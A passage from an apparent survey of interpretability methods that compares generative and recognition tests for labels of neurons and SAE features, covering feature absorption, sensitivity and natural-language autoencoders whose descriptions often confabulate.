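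The resulting labels had an average AUC of 0.95 on six networks, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, the runner-up. The language model had proposed the winning label for a quarter of the neurons. However, the program and the benchmark used the same image model, so some labels may have won because of quirks in that model's images. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used a different image model for the search, the benchmark scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

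They also tested the labels on existing photographs instead of generated images. A separate model rated how well each photograph matched the label, and they correlated these ratings with the neuron's activations. Their labels again did best on average, but with a correlation of only 0.047. DnD, a program that describes cropped parts of images, averaged 0.041 and did better on both networks trained to recognise scenes. On one of these networks, their labels had an AUC of 0.94 with generated images but a correlation of only 0.036 with photographs. Pictures drawn from such a label nearly always activate the neuron more than random photographs do, yet the label predicts very little of how the neuron responds to photographs in general. Noisy ratings could explain this, but so could labels that cover only a small part of what activates a neuron.

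*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also tests labels on generated images and reports the AUC alongside the mean activation because a neuron may fire strongly on many prompts.

### Stories written for parts of the brain

Researchers can run a generative test on anything whose response they can measure. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan image (2.6 mm across in this study).

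Three people listened to about 20 hours of stories in a scanner. For each voxel, the researchers used the scans to train a model that predicts the voxel's response from a language model's activations on the story. They collected the short phrases with the highest predicted responses, and GPT-4 summarised them in a label such as "food preparation". GPT-4 then wrote new stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's label. The same three people read these stories on a screen in the scanner, at about the pace of speech. If a label is right, its voxel should respond more to its own paragraph than to the others, which serve as controls.

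The test covered 51 voxels, 17 in each of three people, and 41 of them responded more to the paragraphs written from their own labels. With useless labels, about half would have done so. The increase averaged 0.198 standard deviations of the voxel's response and was statistically significant in each person. The researchers estimated that the largest increase they could expect for most voxels was 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations.

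Antonello and colleagues chose favourable voxels, drawn from those where models built on two different language models made the most similar predictions about which phrases would produce a response. This similarity predicted success. When they searched the prefrontal cortex for small areas with stable labels, the new stories significantly raised the response in 47 of 73 areas in one person, but only 21 of 128 in another.

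Besides the labels, GPT-4's instructions included some of the phrases with the highest predicted responses, so a voxel may have responded to those phrases and not to the subject its label describes. Other voxels with the same labels provide a partial check, because the researchers had not picked the phrases for them. Their responses rose by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for the chosen voxels. Most of the effect therefore also appeared in the other voxels, although voxels with the same label probably share some of their phrases.

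The written stories also helped separate subjects that usually occur together. Three brain regions known to respond to places each responded to paragraphs written for the other two. The researchers then looked for labels whose stories would activate one region more than the others, and had GPT-4 write, for example, about named locations without giving directions. "Location names" worked for one region and "unappetizing foods" for another, while "spatial positioning and directions" still activated all three. The region that responded to "unappetizing foods" is well known for its response to scenes, and "scenes and settings" had also activated it, so the result does not show that its function is to detect unappetizing food. Even a label that passes a carefully controlled generative test may describe only a small part of what a region responds to.

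Antonello and colleagues make a similar point about a voxel labelled "birthdays", which they think more likely responds to social gatherings in general. A paragraph about a birthday party would activate the voxel under either explanation.

### Training a model to raise the score

Once researchers can score a label automatically, they can train a model to write labels that score well. *SAEExplainer* does this with a copy of the language model under study. The copy receives a feature's direction, added to its own activations, and writes a label. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. For each of several thousand further features, it then writes six candidate labels, and a writer produces four texts from each. The reward is the highest activation that any of the four texts reaches. With a(t) for the highest activation in text t,

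reward(label) = max(a(t₁), a(t₂), a(t₃), a(t₄))

The training makes the label with the highest reward more likely and a label with a lower reward less likely. The lower-reward label is normally the best of those at least 15% below the highest, so that the model learns from comparing labels with similar rewards. A second round repeats the process with labels from the improved model.

The table gives the results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 300 features per layer that played no part in training.

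| Source of the label | Generative accuracy, layers 20 and 31 | Labels passing the comparison of means, layers 20 and 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 21%, 28% | 63%, 70% |
| GPT-5 | 39%, 49% | 77%, 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40%, 49% | 71%, 86% |
| Trained model | 46%, 55% | 77%, 84% |

The trained model had the highest generative accuracy on all six layers tested, across three language models. Much of the gain over the default labels does not require this training, since using a stronger model to write the labels nearly doubles their generative accuracy. On layer 31, the trained model's labels are two points behind on the comparison of means, but this could be chance.

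On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, resampling the features gave a 24.5-point lead in generative accuracy over the default labels (95% interval 20.2 to 28.8). The lead over GPT-5's labels was 5.9 points (95% interval 2.2 to 9.7). In the paper's main table this second lead is 3.9 points, which is within the interval. Claude's labels did slightly better than GPT-5's on this layer, but the paper gives no interval for that comparison.

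The labels also helped people recognize which text activated a feature. Three annotators read a label and two similar texts, then chose the text they thought activated the feature. On average, they were right for 43.7 of 50 features with the trained model's labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with Neuronpedia's default labels, compared with 25 expected from guessing. So the training did more than produce strings that happen to activate a feature.

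One feature of Gemma 2 9B illustrates the kind of label the reward selects for. Neuronpedia labels it "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a sentence about HTML written from that label did not activate the feature. The trained model's label names the programming language Dart, its core library "dart:core", a particular file, the "Zone" class and the concepts "async" and "Future". A sentence containing all of these produced an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6.

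The default label is clearly too broad, and the new one includes something that fires the feature very strongly. The sentence activated the feature more than any recorded passage did, perhaps because few people would put so many Dart terms into one sentence. This doesn't show that the new label is accurate, because the sentence would have earned a high reward whether the feature fires on all Dart code, only on the core library, or on similar code in other languages too.

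The reward can favour a label that is too narrow. Suppose a feature reaches 80 on text about Dart's core library and 50 on any other Dart code, and that a writer given the correct label, "Dart code", mentions the library in one text out of five. If the writer produces four texts, there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that none mentions the library, and the reward is then only 50. The narrower label, "Dart's core library", gets 80 every time. During training, the narrower label would therefore often score higher than the correct one and never lower. Generative accuracy would not detect the problem, because every text written from either label scores above half the maximum.

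Taking the maximum also means that labels that are too broad can still earn a high reward. If only a quarter of the texts that fit a label activate the feature, at least one of four will do so 68% of the time. Such a label still tends to score lower than a narrower one, whose texts activate the feature more reliably.

An experiment in *SAEExplainer* suggests that this happens in practice. Raising the number of candidate labels per feature from two to ten increased generative accuracy, but made the labels worse at describing what the model writes when the feature is amplified. The paper attributes this to narrower labels and describes a trade-off between peak activation and breadth. The results from human annotators are only partly reassuring, because the activating texts in that test had high activations, where a narrow label is most likely to fit.

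The other scoring rules have the same bias. In the missing-label check from Oikarinen and colleagues, AUC computed in this direction fell for only 53% of neurons, and the difference in means fell for only 60%. In their extra-label check, both scores fell for more than 99% of neurons. If the neuron that fires on pets is labeled "dog", neither the inputs written from the label nor unrelated controls, such as sentences about tax law, will include cats, so the test won't show that the neuron fires on them too.

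Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend combining P(A | C), measured on written inputs, with P(C | A), measured on recorded ones, as Huang and colleagues did. A label that covers only dogs would score poorly on the second measure. The combination could also serve as a training reward, but a judge would then have to read recorded passages for every candidate label.

### When the writer is the problem

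A writer can make a poor label look good by packing a sentence with the label's keywords. In the Dart example, one term may have caused the whole activation, which would leave the rest of the label untested. Researchers could remove the terms one at a time, or ask for sentences that express the concept without the label's words. They could also use the same words with a different meaning. Han and colleagues did this for a feature labelled as responding to locks in computer code, and a sentence about a door lock did not activate it.

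Writers also tend to produce typical cases. If a label is wrong on 5% of the sentences a writer would produce, a set of ten will include no such sentences about 60% of the time. Instructions to vary the text help only if they make such sentences more likely. Zaigrajew and colleagues vary the camera angle and lighting in their image prompts, but the five resulting pictures all show an equally typical hen.

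Generative models cannot produce good examples of every concept. *CoSy* gives "white objects" as a label that image models may struggle to draw, and Zaigrajew and colleagues found the same problem with "weighted axis". In text, the instructions can also exclude some features. *SAEExplainer* requires natural, grammatical English sentences of at most 30 words, which rules out any feature that needs several paragraphs of context. A label about HTML tags for superscript still reached a generative accuracy of 100%, so the requirement for natural English is not always an obstacle.

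Researchers can test whether poorly written inputs caused a failure by checking the inputs against the label before running the model. Antonello and colleagues had a language model rate how much of each paragraph was relevant to its label. In the person whose results they analysed, the paragraphs matched their labels well, and how well they matched was almost unrelated to whether the voxel responded (correlation −0.05). They concluded that poor writing did not explain the failures.

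A label may contain examples that the writer copies. One label from *SAEExplainer* describes mentions of Wi-Fi and wireless network settings, then lists "wifi", "ssid", "wireless", "network", "WPA" and "802.11". A writer can get a perfect score by putting one of these terms in every sentence, even if the feature fires on nothing else to do with wireless networks. Removing the list before the writer sees the label, or forbidding the listed terms, would test whether the general description is correct.

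## When the two tests disagree about the same label, and why

A label can pass a recognition test and fail a generative test, or the reverse. Han and colleagues ran both tests on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. Neuronpedia's labels scored between 0.52 and 0.70 on prediction in every layer, but their generative accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.75. The table shows four of the twelve layers and the average of all twelve. It also shows scores for the labels that Han and colleagues' own program, SAGE, wrote for the same features.

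| Model and layer | Neuronpedia, generation | Neuronpedia, prediction | SAGE, generation | SAGE, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 11 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 7 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 23 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The two scores are on different scales, so we compare layers on each score separately. The Neuronpedia labels for Gemma's layer 3 and Qwen's layer 11 score about the same on prediction, but sentences written from the Gemma labels succeed 75% of the time, compared with 12% for the Qwen labels. Across the twelve layers, the two scores correlate at only 0.26. With so few features per layer, some of this mismatch is noise.

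SAGE tests its labels while it writes them:

1. A language model reads the ten passages that fire the feature most strongly and proposes four hypotheses, including at least one about what will not fire it.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes a test sentence, and the program records the feature's activation.
3. The model then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and tries a different sentence.
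4. Once it has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or run out of turns, it combines the accepted ones into a label.

This tends to make labels narrower, because a sentence that fits a hypothesis but doesn't activate the feature shows that the hypothesis is too broad. Neuronpedia describes one feature of GPT-OSS-20B as responding to land-based contexts such as habitats, animals or planets, but SAGE found that it responds to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it.

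SAGE has an advantage on the generative test because it chooses labels by a very similar procedure. Its gain on prediction is smaller but is better evidence that the labels improved, because SAGE does not use the prediction score. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, both scores rose a lot. In layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, generative accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.23, which could be chance, and prediction did not change.

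### Two scores on one scale

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for a generative score and a recognition score, the absolute value of the Gini coefficient (2·AUC − 1), which makes the two easier to compare. The generative score, *clarity*, compares the feature's activations on text written from the label with its activations on random recorded text. For the recognition score, *responsiveness*, a judge rates recorded passages by how clearly they express the label's concept, and activations on passages that express it are compared with activations on passages that don't. Purity, the average precision described earlier, uses the same rated passages.

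The table gives average scores for 1,000 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Puri and colleagues wrote one set of labels themselves and took the other from Neuronpedia.

| Labels and SAE size | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues, 16K | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues, 65K | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
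| Neuronpedia, 16K | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia, 65K | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Clarity is lower than responsiveness in every row. With the larger SAE, the clarity of Neuronpedia's labels falls by 0.14 and their responsiveness by only 0.03. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words.

One feature labeled "belt" fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "she has three wins under her belt". A judge who sees that sentence will agree that it mentions a belt, and few of the other sampled passages will mention one, so responsiveness and purity are high. But a writer asked for text about belts will describe leather belts or seat belts, which don't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity and moderate to high scores on the other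 two measures.

The choice of test can even reverse a comparison between neurons and SAE features. When both were labeled by the same procedure, neurons had higher clarity (0.67 against 0.57) but lower responsiveness (0.74 against 0.78) and lower purity (0.61 against 0.69). A high recognition score also doesn't guarantee that a label will pass the generative test. Among another group's labels for Llama 3.1 8B, the top 10% by simulation score had only slightly higher clarity than the rest, and lower purity.

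### A calculation with a rare feature

Suppose a feature fires only on "can't" but is labeled "n't contractions". In a hypothetical corpus of a million sentences, 20,000 contain an "n't" contraction, and 2,000 of those contain "can't".

All 2,000 sentences that fire the feature fit the label, so P(C | A) = 1. Of the 998,000 sentences that don't fire it, 18,000 fit the label anyway, so P(C | not A) = 0.018. With random negatives and a judge who makes no mistakes, the balanced accuracy is

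½ (1 + 0.982) = 0.99

A test with ten random negatives would usually give the label a perfect score, because there is an 83% chance that none of the ten contains an "n't" contraction.

Now suppose a writer uses the different contractions in the same proportions as the corpus. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | C) = P(C | A) · P(A) / P(C) = 1 × 0.002 / 0.02 = 0.1

Only one in ten written sentences fires the feature. The label wrongly covers 1.8% of the sentences that don't fire the feature, but those are nine times as many as the sentences that do. For 90% of the written sentences to fire the feature, the label could wrongly cover at most 222 of the 998,000 non-firing sentences, or about one in 4,500. A recognition test would need thousands of random negatives to confirm that a label is this precise.

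If the negatives are close ones like those Ma and colleagues look for, such as sentences with "won't", the judge accepts them all and balanced accuracy falls to ½ (1 + 0) = 0.5.

The opposite mistake is a label that is too narrow, such as "can't" for a feature that fires on every "n't" contraction. Every sentence written from the label fires the feature, so generative accuracy is 1.0. In the recognition test, the judge recognises only 2,000 of the 20,000 sentences that fire the feature and correctly rejects all the others, so balanced accuracy is ½ (0.1 + 1) = 0.55. F1 is 0.18 for either mistake.

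The 0.55 depends on drawing the positives evenly from all the sentences that activate the feature. If "can't" produces the highest activations and the researchers use only the passages that activate the feature most, every positive will contain "can't" and the narrow label will pass both tests.

### Labels that are too broad

When a label gets a high recognition score but a low generative one, the most common reason is probably that the label is too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the corpus, the label will probably leave out "Hello" and still get a perfect recognition score. The corpus contains no close negatives that would reveal the error, but a writer could supply one by using "Tom" without "Hello" before it. Using regular expressions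 (exact text patterns) as the correct answers, the paper finds that about half of its features had nearly perfect labels, with an F1 of at least 99.5%. The other half had labels that were too broad to varying degrees.

The written sentences can show where such a label goes wrong. If the sentences with "can't" succeed and the ones with "won't" fail, the researcher can easily see how to narrow the label. If every sentence fails, there is nothing to compare, and the researcher has to go back to the recorded passages. In a case like this from *SAEExplainer*, Neuronpedia's label was about third-person singular verbs, but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

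Sometimes neither test will reveal that a label is too broad. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) considers features that seem to detect reasoning. Written reasoning varies widely but often includes a few stock phrases, such as "let us reason step by step" or "therefore". The paper argues that because an SAE is trained to keep few features active, it can capture the stock phrases and miss the rest of the pattern. A judge would find that the label "reasoning" fits the recorded passages, and a writer asked for reasoning would probably write "therefore" as well. To find the error, the writer would have to produce some passages that contain reasoning but no stock phrases, and others that use the phrases without any reasoning.

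### Labels that are too narrow

When a label is too narrow, the written sentences fire the feature, but the judge rejects many of the recorded passages that also fire it. Unrelated control texts won't reveal this mistake, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use closer ones. Their writer produces sentences that fit the label and also near misses, which are close to the label in meaning but fall outside it. Let Act be the share of fitting sentences that fire the feature and Bnd the share of near misses that do not. The score is their harmonic mean,

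2 · Act · Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

and a label passes only if both shares reach 0.8. For a feature that fires on all pets and has the label "dog", a near miss might be a sentence about a cat. The feature would fire on it, which lowers Bnd.

On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, labels from SAGE scored 78.3% and labels from Liu and colleagues' program scored 91.4%. Their program revises labels using this kind of feedback, so it has the same advantage here that SAGE had in its own comparison.

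When Bnd is low, the program's instructions suggest adding exclusions to the label and writing harder near misses. But a low Bnd means the feature fired on sentences outside the label, so the label should normally be wider. In the pet example, "dogs, but not cats" would be a worse label than "dog".

Near misses help only if the writer thinks of the right ones. Liu and colleagues also run a search that doesn't depend on a writer's ideas, putting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ..." and recording which tokens fire the feature. In one of their examples, this search found triggers missing from the available recorded passages. A feature that needs several words of context may not respond to such short inputs, so the program can also change the template.

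### Features with several meanings

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a label is too narrow if it names only one of a polysemantic feature's meanings. For example, a feature might fire equally often on Socrates and on Los Angeles. If the label is "Socrates", every sentence written from it activates the feature, but the judge recognises only half of the positives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A label meant to cover both triggers, such as "famous names", is too broad, and most sentences written from it will not activate the feature. The same feature can therefore produce either kind of disagreement, depending on how the label handles its second meaning.

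The positives that the judge rejects usually show which problem it is. If a feature for pets is labeled "dog", the rejected passages will be about cats and other pets, and a wider label like "pets" would cover them all. If the rejected passages are about something unrelated, the feature needs two labels. SAGE can accept more than one label because it keeps several hypotheses. For one feature of Qwen3-4B, it accepted the word "amnesty" along with "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not "Amsterdam" or "hamster". These triggers share some letters but are unrelated in meaning, so someone who read only the passages about amnesties would have missed half of the label.

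A low purity score is also a sign that a feature has several meanings. Puri and colleagues found a feature that had low purity for this reason, even though its label captured its main concept.

### Writers that miss the target

Generative accuracy can also be low because the writer produced poor examples of the label. To check this, researchers can look for recorded text that fits the label but wasn't used to write it. If the feature fires on most of that text but on few of the writer's examples, the examples are probably the problem.

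Tian and colleagues ran into this problem when they had language models write text resembling a feature's known triggers. GPT-4.1 mini's texts were comparable to those of the full GPT-4.1, but the smaller GPT-4.1 nano had trouble with the task. Even with GPT-4.1 mini, about 30% of the texts had five or fewer tokens before the word that was supposed to activate the feature. The feature failed to activate more often in these texts, perhaps because a model has little context so early in a passage.

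### Features that miss cases

An accurate label and a good writer aren't enough if the feature fires on only some of the texts that it should respond to. Tian and colleagues' measure of feature sensitivity checks for this without using a label. They computed it as follows:

1. They ran two million tokens of text through the model and collected 15 passages that fired the feature, ten with the highest activations and five sampled with a preference for strong ones. Each passage included ten tokens on either side of the trigger.
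2. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1 mini, with the triggers marked, and asked for new texts that keep what the passages share and vary only in the ways the passages do.
3. They ran ten new texts through the model and counted the share on which the feature fired at all.

In early trials, Tian and colleagues gave the writer an automatically written label along with the examples, and the new texts activated the feature less often than texts written from the examples alone. From the samples they inspected, they concluded that the labels were sometimes too general.

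The correlation between sensitivity and the recognition score was only 0.24. Of the 1,347 features with high recognition scores, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts. Each feature had only ten texts, so some of these low sensitivity scores are probably due to chance. But if every feature fired on 85% of such texts, and the ten texts were independent, chance would produce only about 13 of them. Other features had high sensitivity and a low recognition score. Most of these looked interpretable on inspection, so Tian and colleagues attribute their low recognition scores to noise in the recognition test.

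Human annotators also checked whether the texts that failed to fire a feature resembled its known triggers. They saw several passages that fire the feature and one other text, without knowing where that text came from, and rated how closely it matched the passages. All the features in this check had recognition scores of at least 0.9.

| Source of the text | Number of texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
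| Written for the feature, but did not fire it | 62 | 79% indistinguishable, one text unrelated |
| Recorded, and fires the feature | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

The texts that failed to activate the feature looked almost as good as recorded texts that did, so careless writing is an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. People may still have overlooked a difference, such as the exact word before the trigger. Eight features with recognition scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues suspect that the texts for three of these features failed because they began with the trigger.

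It is hard to distinguish a bad label from an unreliable feature, because any feature has some exact description, even if it is only a list of everything that fires it. If the description is short, like "'Tom' after 'Hello'", the old label was too broad. If nobody can say what separates the texts that fire the feature from the ones that don't, it is more useful to say that the feature misses cases.

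### Larger SAEs

Larger SAEs had less sensitive features. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend on two models and in seven SAE designs, including a design meant to avoid the problems of larger SAEs. The trend remained after they adjusted for how often the features fire. They had to exclude 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest, so the comparison covers only the more common and simpler features. Other cutoffs gave the same result. Less sensitive features, and not only the labels, could therefore explain part of the drop in clarity that Puri and colleagues found in their larger SAE.

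Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, offer a different explanation, which is the number of features allowed to fire on each input. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input and set the rest to zero. On GPT-2, they varied k and the total number of features separately, and measured how often a feature that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase. For rare features, those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, this rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. It hardly changed as the total number of features rose from 3,072 to 12,288.

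A larger k includes features with scores close to the cutoff, which a small change in wording can push out. When k was 128, one rare feature ranked 128th on a sentence but 155th on a paraphrase. The margin by which a feature's score exceeded the cutoff predicted fairly well whether the feature would drop out (AUC 0.73 in the main experiment and up to 0.85 in other layers).

Tian and colleagues report the opposite for the equivalent of k in their SAEs. With the number of features held fixed, SAEs with more active features per input had higher average sensitivity. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied rare features in much smaller SAEs, and averaged the activations over a whole text before measuring whether a feature fires. In a separate check on Gemma 2 9B, they kept k at 64 and quadrupled the number of features. Sensitivity for rare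 features fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647, which is at least in the same direction as Tian and colleagues' result.

Training can partly fix this. When Huang, Jiang and colleagues added a penalty that keeps a text's active features ranked above their competitors on a paraphrase of that text, sensitivity for rare features in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts. The same penalty made almost no difference on Gemma.

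### Feature absorption

A feature can also miss cases because a more specific feature fires in its place, which researchers call feature absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia. Any text about India is also about Asia, but an SAE can represent it with one active feature instead of two by learning one feature for India and another for Asia except India.

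The penalty on feature activations used to train many SAEs can make a general feature stop firing where a more specific one fires. Suppose the model represents "Asia" by a direction a and "India" by a direction b, which are perpendicular and have length 1, and its activation on the word "India" is a + b. With separate features for a and b, each has an activation of 1 and the penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. If the India feature instead points in the direction (a + b)/√2, it can reconstruct a + b by itself with an activation of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the second solution. The Asia feature doesn't fire on "India" but still fires on Asian countries that have no feature of their own.

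Suppose a feature labeled "Asian countries" doesn't fire on India because India has a feature of its own, a problem called absorption. A judge would find that the label fits every passage that activates the feature, but a writer working from the label would probably mention India early on and get no activation. Writers tend to choose well-known cases, and those may be the most likely to have their own features, so absorption could lower generative accuracy more than its overall frequency suggests.

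Researchers often measure absorption using words that begin with a given letter, because the correct answer is never in doubt. They train a probe to detect words that start with S, for example, and look for words that the probe classifies correctly while the main S feature is inactive. If another feature is active on such a word and its direction is close to the probe's, they count the word as absorbed.

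*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) questions the simple picture of a specific concept inside a general one. In the SAEs it examined with the most absorption, about half of the tokens on which the absorbing features fired did not begin with the letter. One feature fired on 4,379 tokens, of which only 56% began with S. Each absorbing feature also accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the main feature missed, so a researcher might have to find dozens of them to explain the misses. Some SAEs also missed many tokens on which no other feature for that letter fired, and absorption does not explain those misses.

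### From the scores to the cause

Even a label that passes both tests may fit other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that experts wrote for 722 features of two models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 101 features shared the label "plural nouns". Some of this repetition is harmless, since those features come from 18 layers and a model may well represent plural nouns in many of them. But the experts noted that some of these features fire mainly in algebra or scientific text. The label is too broad for those features, and a generative test should show this.

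McCann proposes a recognition test in which the negatives are texts that activate a similar feature but not the labeled one. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann did not run this test.

The table below lists the likely cause of each pattern of results, though several causes can occur together. A high recognition score may not depend on the label at all, as happened with Chen's mark-counting rule. Giving the judge another feature's label is a quick way to test for this before looking for other causes.

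| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition high, generation low; the sentences that fail have something in common | Label too broad | Narrow the label, then repeat the recognition test with close negatives |
| Generation high, recognition low; the positives that the judge rejects are related to the label | Label too narrow | Write near misses just outside the label and see whether they fire the feature |
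| Generation high, recognition low; the rejected positives are about something unrelated | Polysemantic feature | Write a label for each group of passages and test each one separately |
| Recognition high, generation low; recorded text that fits the label fires the feature | Weak writer | Have a judge compare the new sentences with the label, and try a second writer |
| Recognition high, generation low; texts written from examples without the label also fail | Feature misses cases | See whether another feature fires on the failed texts, or whether this one falls just below the cutoff |
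| Both high | Label correct, or too narrow and tested only on the strongest passages | Use positives from the whole range of activations, near misses, and texts that fire similar features |
| Both low | Label wrong, or no clear pattern to describe | See whether people can pick the odd one out among the feature's passages without a label |

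## Explanations decoded from a model's activations

A feature label has to cover every input that activates the feature. Other tools take a single activation, recorded at one word of one text, and explain it in sentences. One such tool, the activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Its prompt contains the question, with the activation inserted in place of a word. Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know, for example because they wrote the instructions that the model being explained was following.

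One weakness of oracles is that the question can suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores of oracles trained for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated reason involving memorable brand names. The oracles had been trained on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

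### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Their main method, the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), needs no question. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer that describes an activation and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study. Each training step goes like this:

1. Run the model under study on ordinary text and record its activation h at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Scale h to length 1.
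2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The verbalizer writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. Give the description, and nothing else, to the reconstructor, which produces a list of numbers ĥ.
4. Compute the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Adjust the reconstructor so that ĥ moves closer to h. At the same time, use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

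This reward doesn't depend on whether the text is readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation, and added a penalty for departing from their style. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

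FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always answered h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training on the summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the full procedure reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This is a generative test. The reconstructor produces an internal state from the explanation alone, and the researchers compare it with the real one. When a writer produces test sentences instead, the model under study has to respond to them, but it never runs on the reconstructor's output.

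The verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, so the reconstructor is not an independent check on the explanations. The two could develop a code in which, say, the order of the passages carries information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

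Researchers can supply the missing check by putting a rebuilt activation back into the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some completions were odd. Replacing the model's activation with the rebuilt one changed nothing in Opus 4.6. In the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA worked on the layer where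 earlier research had located rhyme planning.

### Descriptions that rebuild well and are false

NLA descriptions often make false statements about the text that the model was reading, which researchers call confabulation. In September 2026, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured this with three judges. All three are the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but each sees different material:

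- The usefulness judge sees the description and a question with a choice of answers, such as which of ten passages continues the text, or whether the model will refuse the request.
- The support judge sees the description and the source text. It splits the description into separate claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It skips predictions about upcoming text and claims about the model's hidden computation.
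- The writing judge sees only the description and counts passages that are unclear, inconsistent or repetitive.

Picking the right continuation is a recognition test. Using descriptions from the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models, the judge chose correctly 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet 76% to 93% of the claims the judge could check in the same NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted. Lek and colleagues then trained their own NLAs, some with the same method and others with a new method called Flow-NLA.

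| Model and training method | Correct continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B, standard | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B, standard | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B, Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

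A judge can often pick the right continuation from the topic alone, so Lek and colleagues also used pairs of similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the judge's probability of the correct answer when it had the right description with its probability when it had the other text's description. The gap widened during training, so the descriptions came to carry more specific information. Most of the gap arose because the wrong description misled the judge. The right description raised the typical probability of the correct answer from 50% to between 68% and 82%, depending on the model.

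In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three contradict the source, but the description correctly states that the sentence has just revealed someone's real name and is about to end. If that information accounts for most of the activation, the reconstructor can closely approximate the activation despite the wrong names. An invented name may even help by indicating that a full name appeared at that point.

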